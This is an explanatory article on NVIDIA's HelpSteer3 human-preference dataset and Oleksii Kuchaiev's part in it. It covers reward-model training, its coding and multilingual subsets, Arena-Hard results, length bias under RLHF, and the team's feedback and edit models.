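# Oleksii Kuchaiev and HelpSteer3: coding and multilingual preferences, and feedback and edit models for better answers

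## What is HelpSteer3, and what was Oleksii Kuchaiev's part in it?

HelpSteer3 is a collection of human judgements of AI-written answers. The chip company NVIDIA released it in March 2025 under the CC-BY-4.0 licence, which lets anyone, including businesses, reuse the data if they credit the source. People compared pairs of answers to the same request, wrote comments on how helpful each answer was, and rewrote some of the answers to fix the faults described in the comments. The requests cover general questions, science, programming and 13 languages besides English. Oleksii Kuchaiev, who works at NVIDIA, is the last-listed author of both papers on the dataset, and Zhilin Wang is the first.

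Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 had recently made large gains by writing out their working before they answer. Training of that kind mostly needs tasks with checkable answers, such as maths problems with known results or programs that can be tested. In *HelpSteer3*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) point out that there is no answer key for writing a speech for an important event, finding a good research idea or planning how to deliver complex software. They also cite OpenAI's finding that people preferred GPT-4o, which does not reason first, to o1 for personal writing. From this single comparison of two 2024 models, they draw the modest conclusion that reasoning is promising but other methods should complement it. Their own method copies how people improve a draft, by asking others for comments and then revising.

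### Reward models, RLHF and best-of-n

Chatbot developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, to make their models helpful. First, people compare two answers to the same request and choose the better one. Developers use those choices to train a reward model, which takes a request and an answer and outputs a number that should be higher for answers people would prefer. The chatbot then generates many answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the chatbot more likely to produce answers that score well. The reward model replaces human judges at this stage because they could not read every answer that a training run produces.

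A common training rule for reward models, the Bradley-Terry loss, fits on one line. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, write it for a request x, a preferred answer y_c and a rejected answer y_r:

loss = −log σ( r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r) )

Here r is the reward model's score, and σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The loss is about 0.13 if the preferred answer scores two points above the rejected one and about 2.13 if it scores two points below, so training pushes the two scores towards the right order. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so a score is useful mainly for comparison with the score of another answer to the same request.

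It is also hard to tell from a single number what went wrong. Wang and colleagues give the example of an answer thousands of words long that loses marks for factual correctness. A written comment can show where the mistake is, which the mark alone does not. They cite earlier work by Sean Welleck and others, who found that written feedback helped models more than a bare rating on maths, constrained writing and making text less toxic. But that feedback came from comparing the answer with a known correct one. It was still unclear whether comments would help where no correct answer exists, and HelpSteer3 gave the team the data to test this.

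RLHF changes a model during training, while inference-time scaling improves answers without further training by using more computation when the model responds. The simplest form is best-of-n, which samples n answers, scores each with a reward model and returns the one with the highest score. Suppose someone asks for a retirement speech for a colleague, and the model writes four drafts that score 2.1, 3.4, 1.7 and 2.9. Best-of-4 returns the second draft, using roughly four times the computation of writing one draft, plus the scoring.

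Best-of-n works only as well as the reward model picks, and it cannot return anything better than the best draft. If all four drafts leave out the colleague's name, so does the chosen answer. A comment followed by a revision could add the name, and the feedback and edit models that the team trained on HelpSteer3 are based on this idea. Best-of-n is the obvious method to compare them with, since both approaches use extra computation on a single request.

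### How Arena-Hard works

The team tested its largest systems on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 difficult prompts. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, started with 200,000 prompts from users of Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between the answers of two chatbots. They removed duplicates, longer conversations and non-English prompts, and sorted the rest into 4,000 topics. GPT-4-Turbo then checked each prompt for seven qualities, including specificity, domain knowledge and the need for problem-solving. Li and colleagues dropped prompts with fewer than six of these qualities and topics that averaged under five, then drew two prompts from each of 250 randomly chosen topics.

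Such a filter favours technical work. Wang and colleagues report that more than half of the prompts are about coding; one is about how memory affects the performance of a Node.js program on Amazon's Lambda service. This makes Arena-Hard an odd benchmark for a paper on open-ended tasks, but even its coding prompts are open-ended in the sense that matters for the method, because an AI judge marks the whole answer, including the explanation, and no code is run against tests.

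The HelpSteer3 experiments used GPT-4-1106-preview, an OpenAI model from November 2023, as the judge. It compared each answer with one from a fixed baseline, GPT-4-0314, released in March 2023. In the procedure Li and colleagues describe, the judge first produces its own solution, then rates its preference on a five-point scale. It judges each prompt twice, with the order of the answers swapped, because a judge model may favour an answer for its position. The resulting 1,000 judgements give a win rate against the baseline. Li and colleagues estimate a 95% confidence interval by randomly resampling the judgements 100 times and recomputing the score each time.

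Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Instruct, the NVIDIA model that wrote the first drafts in the main experiments, scored 85.0, plus or minus 1.5 points, before any feedback or editing. This roughly means that the judge preferred its answers to the baseline's 85% of the time, and a true rate from 83.5% to 86.5% would fit the data. The interval covers chance variation in the judgements but not a consistent bias in the judge, such as a preference for long answers.

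Li and colleagues compared Arena-Hard's ranking of 20 leading models with Chatbot Arena's ranking from human votes and found a Spearman correlation of 93.2%, where 100% would mean the same order throughout. This is good evidence that Arena-Hard can tell a strong model from a weak one, but much weaker evidence that it can separate two systems a point or two apart. The HelpSteer3 paper's headline score of 92.7 is about that close to its nearest competitors' scores. LMArena's *arena-hard-viewer* also includes version 2.0 of the benchmark, but the HelpSteer3 scores are from the original.

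### From HelpSteer to HelpSteer3

The series began in November 2023 with HelpSteer, for which annotators rated answers on five scales: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. One model wrote all the answers, and one person rated each of them. Wang, Dong and colleagues report in *HelpSteer2* that the June 2024 successor used answers from six models, included some requests that came at the end of a longer conversation, and had three to five people rate each answer.

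The team carried its method for handling disagreement between raters over into HelpSteer3. If five people rate an answer 0, 0, 0, 0 and 4, the plain average is 0.8. The team instead averages the three ratings that agree most, here giving 0, and discards the task if even those three are far apart. For helpfulness, agreement between raters on Cohen's kappa, a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after the team worked with its annotation vendor on how to read the guidelines. It reached 0.791 after the team removed the most disputed tasks, though part of that increase is automatic, since removing disagreements raises agreement. Removing these tasks makes the training data cleaner but also excludes requests on which reasonable people differ.

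In October 2024 the team added direct comparisons of the same answers. Annotators chose which of two answers was better and by how much, from "slightly" to "much", and gave a reason. They could mark both answers invalid but could not call a tie. Wang and colleagues wanted comparisons because two answers can earn the same mark for helpfulness even when one is better. Among pairs with equal helpfulness marks, annotators showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of cases. The team trained a reward model on this dataset, HelpSteer2-Preference, and then used RLHF to produce Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Instruct. The HelpSteer3 experiments later used the reward model to pick among answers and Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Instruct to write them.

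HelpSteer2 had only about 10,000 pairs, and its prompts were in English and left out coding. HelpSteer3 expanded to cover coding, science and other languages. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report 40,476 comparisons in the part of the data that ranks answers. Its written feedback and human edits were new to the series.

### The two papers and Kuchaiev's role

The paper on feedback and editing came first. It appeared on 6 March 2025 under a title beginning *Dedicated Feedback and Edit Models*, and neither the title nor the abstract mentioned HelpSteer3. The revised version is called *HelpSteer3*. Its subtitle emphasizes the human-made data over the models, and its list of contributions starts with the release of the data. Wang and colleagues published it at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) in Vienna in July 2025. The paper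 on preferences, which adds comparisons for the same prompts and answers, dates from May 2025. They published it in the Datasets and Benchmarks Track of NeurIPS 2025, a large machine-learning conference.

Each paper is the work of nine authors and the thousands of annotators who wrote the judgements. Kuchaiev is listed last, a position that in machine learning often goes to a senior researcher who led or supervised the group, but the order of names alone does not establish what Kuchaiev did. Kuchaiev has long been involved in this line of work, and is also the last author of the HelpSteer and HelpSteer2 papers and a co-author of HelpSteer2-Preference.

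Kuchaiev also worked on NeMo-Aligner, the toolkit the team used to train its HelpSteer3 models. It can align very large models using as many as a thousand graphics processors. In *NeMo-Aligner*, which lists Kuchaiev as last author, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2024) call aligning language models with human values and preferences "essential for making them helpful and safe". This jointly written sentence is the closest thing on record to a statement by Kuchaiev on why alignment matters.

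There is little public information about Kuchaiev personally. Kuchaiev's profile on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models and datasets, lists NVIDIA as the affiliation and "deep learning for conversational ai" as the interest, but gives no job title. It lists one article, which announces NVIDIA's release of six million multilingual reasoning examples. In December 2024 the profile showed Kuchaiev updating the HelpSteer and HelpSteer2 datasets, so the involvement included routine upkeep. Web searches turn up no talk, interview or statement by Kuchaiev on AI risk or governance.

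### Why human labels, and why an open licence

Paying people to judge answers is slow and expensive. By 2023, GPT-4 could do it more cheaply, and two popular datasets, UltraFeedback and Nectar, used its judgments. Wang and colleagues explained in the HelpSteer2 paper why they did not want to rely on such data. Leading developers keep their alignment data private, even when they publish their models, as Meta does with Llama. The strong public datasets were labeled by GPT-4, and legal risk often kept companies from using them. According to the HelpSteer2 abstract, the restrictions come from the model providers. The datasets that companies could use freely were made by people and were weaker. HelpSteer2 was an attempt to make a strong dataset that companies could use freely, and HelpSteer3 continues that effort.

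In the preference paper, Wang and colleagues also argue that human labels are better than GPT-4's. A dataset labelled by GPT-4 can be no more accurate than GPT-4, which they report picks the right answer 86.0% of the time on RewardBench, a test for reward models. Reward models trained on good human data do substantially better, and the team's own model from October 2024 reached 94.1%. GPT-4 also tends to prefer its own answers and those of models trained to imitate it. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists to label data, although they had the strongest models.

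Human labels do not guarantee quality. According to the same paper, the early human-made datasets HH-RLHF and Open Assistant were low in quality, partly because of loose controls on annotators, and GPT-4 labelled better. The argument for human labels therefore applies to carefully checked ones. HelpSteer3's annotators had to meet entry requirements for the specialist subjects and were not allowed to use language models.

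The 86.0% figure comes from RewardBench, which Wang and colleagues later in the paper call no longer relevant for the best reward models, in part because GPT-4 helped decide some of its correct answers. That flaw should raise GPT-4's score, so correcting it would not strengthen the case for GPT-4 labels. A more serious limit is that the accuracy argument concerns a model from 2023 and weakens as stronger models become available for labelling, though the argument from licences does not depend on how good the labeller is.

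Because of the licence, the team rebuilt some of the conversations. Many prompts came from chats that users had shared with ChatGPT's replies included, and the team replaced those replies with new ones from models whose terms allow commercial use. It also signed a contract that let it publish answers from two models made by the French company Mistral. This kept GPT-4 out of the training labels, but GPT-4 was still the judge on Arena-Hard. Its bias toward its own style should, if anything, favour the GPT-4 baseline and lower the team's scores, though its other biases could raise them.

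NVIDIA has commercial reasons to give such data away. Bryan Catanzaro, a vice-president at the company, called its open AI programme a business decision, not charity, in a January 2026 interview with Interconnects, *Why Nvidia builds open models with Bryan Catanzaro*. Building models teaches NVIDIA what its future chips must do well, and more people building AI means more customers for those chips. He was speaking of Nemotron, NVIDIA's family of open models, and counted datasets as part of that effort.

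## What do the coding and multilingual preferences teach a reward model?

HelpSteer3-Preference has four subsets: general, STEM, coding, and multilingual, which covers requests in languages other than English. Wang and colleagues trained reward models on these subsets separately and together. The multilingual comparisons mainly made a reward model's scores less sensitive to answer length. A model trained only on the coding comparisons did badly on coding tests.

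### Prompts, answers and annotators

The coding and multilingual prompts come from ShareGPT, a collection of about 90,000 conversations that people had with ChatGPT up to April 2023 and then shared. The general and science prompts come from WildChat, a collection of a million conversations that runs to April 2024. For each prompt, the team used answers from two of 17 models that were popular in August 2024. These models ranged from a Google model with 2 billion parameters to an NVIDIA model with 340 billion. The team filtered out unsafe prompts and answers beforehand, so the comparisons contain little about when a model should refuse.

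Scale AI, a data-labelling company, recruited the annotators for the general, science and coding subsets, and the translation company Translated recruited those for the multilingual one. More than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions took part. Science annotators needed a relevant degree, coding annotators needed experience as software engineers, and multilingual annotators had to be fluent in the language. Most general annotators (57%) were in the United States. The coding annotators were more spread out, with 25% in the United States, 20% in India and 15% in Egypt.

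| Subset | Comparisons | Source of prompts | Agreement (weighted kappa) | Extra length of preferred answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 18,638 | WildChat | 0.896 | 8.7% |
| Science | 4,918 | WildChat | 0.894 | 10.6% |
| Coding | 8,857 | ShareGPT | 0.897 | 19.4% |
| Multilingual | 8,063 | ShareGPT | 0.857 | 3.6% |
| All | 40,476 | | 0.890 | |

The coding subset covers 14 programming languages. Python accounts for 38.2% of it, and JavaScript, HTML and CSS, which the team counts as one language, account for another 23.3%. The multilingual subset covers 13 natural languages. Chinese makes up 30.2% of it, followed by Korean, French and Spanish at about 10% each. Indonesian is the least common at 2.1%, or roughly 170 comparisons. The subsets do not overlap, so there are no coding questions in Korean, for example.

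### From judgements to a training signal

Annotators rated each pair on a scale from -3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no option for zero. As with HelpSteer2, three to five people judged each pair, and the team averaged the three judgements that agreed most. The team dropped pairs where those three were more than two points apart, and rounded the remaining averages to whole numbers. The published data includes pairs whose average rounded to zero, but the team did not train reward models on them.

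Filtering accounts for part of the high agreement of 0.89. Wang and colleagues give no unfiltered figure for HelpSteer3, but they reported that the same kind of filtering raised agreement on the HelpSteer2 comparisons from 0.489 to 0.843, and that dropping the zeros raised it to 0.878. The 0.89 therefore describes the consistency of the cleaned labels, and two annotators picked at random would probably agree much less often.

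The strength of each preference enters the training through a variant of the Bradley-Terry loss that the team introduced with HelpSteer2-Preference:

loss = −m log σ( r_chosen − r_rejected )

Here m is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". When the rejected answer scores two points above the chosen one, the loss is 2.13 for a slight preference and 6.38 for a strong one. The mistake on the strong preference therefore changes the model three times as much, much like showing it that pair three times. An older variant puts m inside the brackets, which pushes the two scores at least m points apart. On the HelpSteer2 comparisons, the scaled loss reached 92.7% on RewardBench, while the plain and older versions both reached 91.5%.

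### Which subsets gave the best scores

The team started from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, and added a layer that outputs a single score. They tested the resulting reward models on two benchmarks of paired answers, where guessing would get half the pairs right. RM-Bench covers chat, maths, code and safety, and in its chat pairs the wrong answer can differ from the right one by a single word. JudgeBench covers knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding, and one answer in each pair is objectively correct.

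| Training data | RM-Bench (%) | JudgeBench (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Multilingual only | 82.4 | 69.4 |
| General, science and coding (the "English model") | 79.9 | 73.7 |
| All four subsets | 78.5 | 68.9 |
| Science only | 78.4 | 68.9 |
| General only | 77.1 | 69.7 |
| Coding only | 73.5 | 72.0 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | 77.3 | 68.6 |

Wang and colleagues emphasize that their best scores are about ten points above the best earlier published results, 70.1% on RM-Bench and 64.3% on JudgeBench. On RM-Bench, a good part of that gain seems to come from the newer starting model. The team's October 2024 reward model, built on Llama 3.1 with HelpSteer2 data, scored 70.7%, while a model built on Llama 3.3 with the HelpSteer2 comparisons scored 77.3%.

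The fairest test of the new data compares it with the old data on the same starting model. A model trained on all of HelpSteer3-Preference beats one trained on its much smaller predecessor by only 1.2 points on RM-Bench and 0.3 on JudgeBench. The gain reaches about five points on each benchmark only when the team picks the best subset for that benchmark, and a different model is best on each. JudgeBench has only 350 pairs, so the English model's lead over the model trained on everything amounts to 17 pairs.

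### Why the multilingual model was less sensitive to length

In RM-Bench's easy pairs, the correct answer is longer or has more formatting, such as headings and bold type. In its hard pairs, the wrong answer is longer or more formatted. The English model did better on easy pairs (92.1% to 86.5%), and the multilingual model did better on hard ones (80.0% to 71.1%). The true gap on hard pairs may be wider, because in the team's later paper on yes-or-no principles the English model scored only 63.5% on them, which fits its overall average better.

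When both answers were short, the English model chose the correct one in 84.6% of cases and the multilingual model in 84.7%. When the team replaced the short wrong answer with a long wrong one, the English model's accuracy fell by 24.8 points, to 59.8%, and the multilingual model's by only 6.4, to 78.3%. Adding formatting to the long wrong answer lowered the English model's accuracy by another 4.9 points and the multilingual model's by 1.6.

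A likely reason is a difference in the training data. Preferred answers were only 3.6% longer than rejected ones in the multilingual subset, but 19.4% longer in the coding subset. The guidelines told annotators that length should seldom matter and that the shorter answer should win a tie. But longer answers often contain more useful information, and a reward model can learn to favor length itself as well as the information.

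The reason the multilingual comparisons differ is less clear. Their annotators gave more hedged judgements, with labels clustering around zero, while labels in the other subsets clustered around "better" in one direction or the other. Wang and colleagues suggest that Translated may have trained its annotators differently from Scale AI, or that the older ShareGPT prompts were easier. Neither explanation is enough alone, because Scale AI also labelled the HelpSteer2 comparisons, which cluster around zero, and the coding prompts also came from ShareGPT. The experiments therefore do not show that judging several languages in itself makes a reward model less sensitive to length.

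### Why coding preferences did not help on coding tests

The model trained only on coding comparisons scored 54.8% on JudgeBench's coding pairs, barely better than guessing, and 65.5% on RM-Bench's. The model trained only on science comparisons scored 66.7% and 68.5%. JudgeBench has only 42 coding pairs, so the two models differ by just five pairs there, but the science-trained model also did better on RM-Bench.

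Both benchmarks take their coding problems from collections where programs are judged only on whether they work. HelpSteer3's coding annotators were asked to consider correctness, but also whether the code followed established style and had enough comments to be readable. Of their written reasons, 55.1% used a word related to correctness and 38.0% used one related to length or detail. A model trained on such judgements can learn to favour well-presented code, and this one had the highest score of all on RM-Bench's easy pairs, 94.0%, but only 52.2% on the hard ones.

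Wang and colleagues suggest combining these comparisons with data that focuses on correctness, which seems sensible because a working program that nobody can maintain is still a poor answer. The coding subset plausibly helps a reward model judge readability well, but their experiments do not test this.

### Reward models that reason first

The team also trained generative reward models, which write a critique of the answers before scoring them. The models scored how helpful each answer was and how strongly one was preferred over the other, and training penalized them more the further their scores were from the annotators'. The starting model had to be good at reasoning. After this training, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct reached only 53.4% on JudgeBench, while a 49-billion-parameter NVIDIA reasoning model reached 75.1%.

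These models did better with mixed data. On a single try, the model trained on all four subsets scored highest on JudgeBench, at 75.1%, and the one trained on the multilingual subset scored highest on RM-Bench, at 84.2%. Averaging 32 critiques and scores for each pair raised the best results to 78.6% and 85.5%, again from two different models.

A generative reward model needs more than 100 times as much computation for one judgement as an ordinary reward model, and taking 32 votes multiplies that by 32. Training it on all subsets took 3,264 hours on a machine with eight H100 graphics processors, compared with 30 hours for the ordinary model. Wang and colleagues considered this much computation impractical for RLHF, which needs a score for every answer the chatbot generates, though NVIDIA later used generative reward models for RLHF.

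### RLHF reverses the order

The team then used three ordinary reward models to train Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with RLHF. The method samples four answers to each prompt and makes an answer more likely if it scores above the average of the other three.

| Reward model used | Its RM-Bench score (%) | Arena-Hard after RLHF | Average answer length on Arena-Hard (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | | 62.4 | 3,020 |
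| Multilingual | 82.4 | 69.8 | 2,946 |
| English | 79.9 | 87.0 | 10,203 |
| October 2024 model | 70.7 | 80.7 | 3,558 |

The reward model with the best RM-Bench score helped least on Arena-Hard. Training with the English reward model raised the Arena-Hard score by 24.6 points, but it also made answers more than three times as long and increased the average number of headings from 0.6 to 9. Preferred answers in the reward model's training data were at most about a fifth longer than rejected ones, so RLHF greatly amplified a modest preference for longer answers.

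In one of the paper's examples, the model was asked to write a folk melody in ABC notation, a way of typing music as letters. The starting model wrote a tune and a short explanation. After RLHF with the English reward model, it also added a guide to the notation, a list of software and tips for composing. The added text wrongly calls the last note, which is four eighth notes long, a whole note. Wang and colleagues argue that beginners may find such detail useful and that skipping text is easier than asking for more, but they acknowledge that not all of it will help real users.

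Answer length cannot fully explain the results, because the October 2024 reward model raised Arena-Hard by 18.3 points while making answers only 18% longer. Differences in training also matter. The run with the English reward model used 430 steps, while the run with the multilingual model used only 90 and had prompts in other languages. But the run with the October 2024 model used just 100 steps, so a short run alone does not explain the multilingual model's small gain.

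Length is a deliberate distraction in RM-Bench's hard pairs, but it can help on Arena-Hard. More detail can make an open-ended answer better, and an AI judge may also favour a longer answer when the extra detail doesn't improve it. The experiment does not separate these two effects, and Wang and colleagues report no Arena-Hard score adjusted for length. The experiment does show that a higher RM-Bench score is a poor guide to which reward model will train the better chatbot, at least as measured by Arena-Hard.

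### Turning written feedback into yes-or-no principles

Preference labels don't include the annotators' reasons, so a reward model trained on them can easily learn to favor length instead. HelpSteer3's written comments supply those reasons. Wang, Zeng and colleagues used these comments in *RLBFF* (September 2025) to train reward models on explicit principles, such as "clarity" or "accuracy of information", that an answer either meets or does not.

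DeepSeek-V3, an open Chinese model, extracted about 1.2 million such judgements from the comments and had to quote the supporting passage for each. The team dropped principles that an answer only partly met and kept only those on which every annotator had made a similar point, which left about 33,000. Three volunteers checked a sample of 126, and their majority view matched the extracted judgement in 88.9% of cases. The reward model takes a request, an answer and a principle, and its score is the log-probability of "yes" minus that of "no".

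On the same prompts and answers, the new method raised an ordinary reward model's score from 78.5% to 83.6% on RM-Bench and from 68.9% to 76.3% on JudgeBench. A generative version scored 86.2% and 81.4%, ranking first on JudgeBench's leaderboard on 24 September 2025. The comparison favours the new method somewhat, because the team gave the model a suitable principle for each category of test question. When the ordinary version used "accuracy of information" for every question, its JudgeBench score fell to 70.9%, so most of the gain there depended on matching the principle to the category.

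The team also used the generative version for RLHF on Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. The model's score on Arena-Hard's second version, which has new prompts and a stronger baseline, rose from 44.0 to 55.6. A conventional reward model trained on HelpSteer3's preferences raised it only to 47.5.

### Do the multilingual preferences help in other languages?

The preference paper doesn't show how well the multilingual model judges answers in languages other than English, such as Korean. It describes none of its benchmarks, including RM-Bench, as testing those languages, and Arena-Hard's makers had removed non-English prompts.

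The principles paper introduces PrincipleBench, a set of 487 pairs based on unreleased yes-or-no labels from HelpSteer3's annotators, covering faults such as repetition or answering in the wrong language. On the multilingual part, the reward model trained on all four subsets scored 90.5% and the English model 84.2%. This suggests that the multilingual comparisons help a reward model judge answers in those languages. But judging by the scores, the multilingual part has only about 95 pairs, so the gap is about six pairs, and the labels come from the same annotation project as the training data.

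In *mR3*, an independent comparison that covers more languages, Anugraha, Hung and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on 72 languages and tested them on benchmarks including one with 23 languages and another with 18. Their 14-billion-parameter model averaged 85.04%, 4.21 points above NVIDIA's 49-billion-parameter multilingual model. The lead may come from the wider language coverage, or from training on reasoning written by a larger OpenAI model, GPT-OSS-120B. Their training data also included HelpSteer3-Preference, so the result is not evidence against that dataset.

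### Use since 2025

NVIDIA has used HelpSteer3 to train its own models. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), it trained a generative reward model with 235 billion parameters on HelpSteer3, Chatbot Arena votes, and synthetic safety examples, then used the model for RLHF. To save computation, NVIDIA had the reward model compare each of 16 sampled answers only with the next one in a circle, which takes 16 comparisons instead of the 120 needed to compare every pair.

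The team again found that outputs grew during training, this time mostly in the reasoning before the answer, so it added a correction that favours shorter outputs within each group. In a group of three answers of 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 words, the first would gain 0.25 points, the second would be unchanged and the third would lose 0.25. The team also applied a similar correction to the reasoning, and the shortest outputs can earn a bonus if their quality is high. NVIDIA reports that verbosity fell by 30% with no loss of accuracy. This is good evidence that developers can control growth in length during RLHF without replacing the preference data.

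*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reused the same data mix and length correction. For *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA combined HelpSteer3 with newer preferences to train a reward model that follows stated principles. This let NVIDIA steer how the chatbot handles safety and describes itself. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) used a generative reward model from this line of work to choose the best of several answers as training examples. By October 2026, *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) had described a new variant of the reward model, newly collected preferences and more attention to answers that mix languages.

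Outside researchers mostly use the preferences to compare training methods. *AdaJudge* (2026) and *ReflectRM* (2026) trained small reward models on them. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) used HelpSteer3 to train a chatbot with only a billion parameters, without a separate reward model. With a standard method, the trained chatbot's answers beat the original model's 59.4% of the time, and the paper's new method raised this to 70.1%. These studies show that the data is useful beyond NVIDIA's large models, but because they hold the data fixed, they cannot show whether it is better than other datasets.

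RM-Bench and JudgeBench are also still used. In October 2026, *Judging the Justification* tested reward models trained on HelpSteer3-Preference on both, and reported that its 8-billion-parameter version beat strong competitors. The scores of 86.2% and 81.4% from September 2025 are therefore best read as records at that time.

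## How do the feedback and edit models improve an answer?

A single run uses three models. A chatbot, such as Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Instruct, drafts an answer. The feedback model reads the request and the draft and writes 10 short critiques, with some randomness so that they differ. Each critique opens with a verdict, from "not helpful" to "perfectly helpful", followed by reasons. The system drops any critique that calls the draft perfectly helpful, because it points to nothing to fix, and picks up to three of the rest at random. The edit model then uses the request, the draft and the chosen critiques to rewrite the whole answer.

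Wang and colleagues include three critiques of a draft literature review on AI in patient care. In one, the feedback model wrote that the review was too long and said too little about the challenges of using AI. In another, it noted that some references were barely related to the topic. The remaining critique was mostly praise, which is common. The team estimates that a typical set of critiques contains only about two suggestions that the edit model can act on.

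### The human critiques and edits

The feedback model learned from human-written critiques of 81,642 answers, with two answers for each of 40,821 requests. Annotators were asked to write 2 to 10 sentences on how helpful each answer was overall. They wrote in English even when the answer was in another language, so the feedback model learned to critique a Korean answer, for example, in English. The team filtered out outlying judgements as it had for the preferences. Critiques of code were the longest, averaging 519 characters, because annotators often had to check the code against real software libraries. Critiques of multilingual answers averaged 339 characters.

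Some critiques are wrong. In one example on the dataset card, a JavaScript program must reverse the order of the words in a sentence and the letters within each word, among other steps. One annotator complained that the program did neither and ignored a 20-word limit, but the code does both and enforces the limit.

A separate pool of annotators edited 14,461 of the answers to address the critiques. The team left out answers that most annotators had called perfectly helpful, because they needed no editing, and those called not helpful, because they needed a complete rewrite. Editors summarised their changes but did not record which critiques they had used, so the team had Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct compare each critique with the summary, and removed the critiques that the summary did not cover. This left an average of 2.3 critiques per edit.

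Edits lengthened coding answers by 782 characters on average, or about 35%. Wang and colleagues think editors were adding comments, explanations and code for unusual cases. In the other subsets the average change was under 100 characters, with general answers growing by 34 and multilingual ones shrinking by 91. Individual edits varied widely, often adding or cutting several hundred characters.

### Good and bad edits

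One request in the data reads only "Tourism marriage". The draft answer explained destination weddings, listed eight of their features and named ten popular places. One annotator found it mostly helpful but thought the item on "unique experiences" was too generic to include. Another only praised it, and the system excluded a third critique that called the answer perfectly helpful.

The good edit removes the item on unique experiences and changes nothing else. The bad edit also removes it, but deletes the item on the local economy, adds a sentence on vendors' prices and ends with a new paragraph about marrying legally at home before a symbolic ceremony abroad. Nobody asked for the extra changes, though a couple planning a wedding might well find the new paragraph useful.

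The dataset has 3,274 such pairs, all from the general and science subsets. On the dataset card, Wang and colleagues admit that they had not clearly told their vendor that edits must follow the critiques. The vendor later redid some of the edits, which left the team with a bad and a good version of the same answer. In the paper, they instead emphasise that editors disagreed with the critiques. When the team checked samples of these disagreements, the critics were right much more often than the editors. Editors also had a reason to overlook serious faults, since fixing them took more work. Bad edits shortened answers by 122 characters on average, while good ones lengthened them by 33.

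"Good" here means only that an edit follows the critiques, and according to the card, a bad edit may still improve the answer. In one of the card's examples, a chatbot tells a user that Power Gum LLC makes a chewing gum called Power Gum, and the user replies "No". An annotator points out that Power Gum is a fishing accessory. The good edit adds the fishing product but still names Power Gum LLC as the gum's maker, while in the bad edit the chatbot says it has no information about the maker. An edit model trained on these pairs learns to follow the critiques, so the quality of its answers depends heavily on whether the critiques are right.

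### Training, and the copying problem

Both models started as Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The team first trained them with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to predict the text a person wrote for a given input. The feedback model had no further training. It learned to imitate human critiques, but its training didn't measure whether a critique led to a better edit.

After fine-tuning, the edit model returned the draft unchanged in about 30% of cases, even when the critiques named clear faults. The human editors had not done this. Wang and colleagues suspect that the training objective encouraged it. People tend to leave most of a draft's opening alone, so a model that copies the draft predicts most of the edited text correctly.

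In an earlier paper, *Aligner*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a small model to correct other models' answers without critiques. They deliberately taught it to copy answers before teaching it to correct them, and this warm-up improved the final results. Copying made sense there because some answers needed no correction. In the HelpSteer3 system, the edit model receives critiques, most of which identify a problem, so returning the draft unchanged is usually a failure.

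To stop the copying, the team trained a separate reward model for edits. Using the Bradley-Terry loss, it learned to score each good edit above the bad edit of the same draft and above the draft itself. The team then trained the edit model against these scores with REINFORCE Leave-One-Out, the RLHF method it also used in the preference experiments. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, had proposed it for language models as a cheaper alternative to the usual method, PPO, which can require four models in memory at once. For each input x, the model samples k outputs, and the method gives output y_i an advantage:

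advantage of y_i = R(y_i, x) − (1 / (k − 1)) × Σ_{j≠i} R(y_j, x)

R is the reward, which includes a small penalty for drifting from the starting model. Suppose four edits of one draft earn rewards of 6, 3, 2 and 1, and the last is an unchanged copy. The first edit's advantage is its reward minus the average of the other three, or 6 − 2 = 4. The second edit's advantage is 0, the third's is about −1.3 and the copy's is about −2.7. Training makes the first edit more likely and discourages the copy most. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that leaving an output's own reward out of the average keeps the training signal unbiased, meaning correct on average.

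The team trained the edit model with four samples per input, and the best version came after only 45 steps. The model then stopped returning unchanged drafts. The Arena-Hard score rose slightly, from 86.4 to 87.0, which is well within the margin of error.

### Results of a single run

The table shows three draft models before and after one round of feedback and editing, with 95% intervals for Arena-Hard. AlpacaEval 2.0 has 805 mostly simple requests, and an AI judge compares each answer with one from GPT-4 Turbo. The version used here adjusts the score for answer length. The last column shows how much longer the answers became on MT Bench, a third benchmark.

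| Draft model | Arena-Hard, draft | Arena-Hard, edited | AlpacaEval, draft to edited | Growth in length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Instruct | 85.0 (83.5–86.5) | 87.0 (85.5–88.7) | 57.6 to 62.8 | 19% |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 62.4 (59.9–64.9) | 74.8 (73.1–77.2) | 35.0 to 36.9 | 29% |
| Gemma-2-27B-IT | 47.5 (45.0–50.2) | 76.2 (73.9–78.5) | 55.9 to 54.1 | 48% |

The result for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct is the most informative because the feedback and edit models are trained copies of the model that wrote the draft, so the 12.4-point gain cannot come from using a larger or newer model. Google's Gemma has fewer than half as many parameters as the edit model, so some of its gain may come from a larger model rewriting its answers. But its edited answers also score well above the 62.4 that Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct gets on its own, so the Gemma drafts contributed something too.

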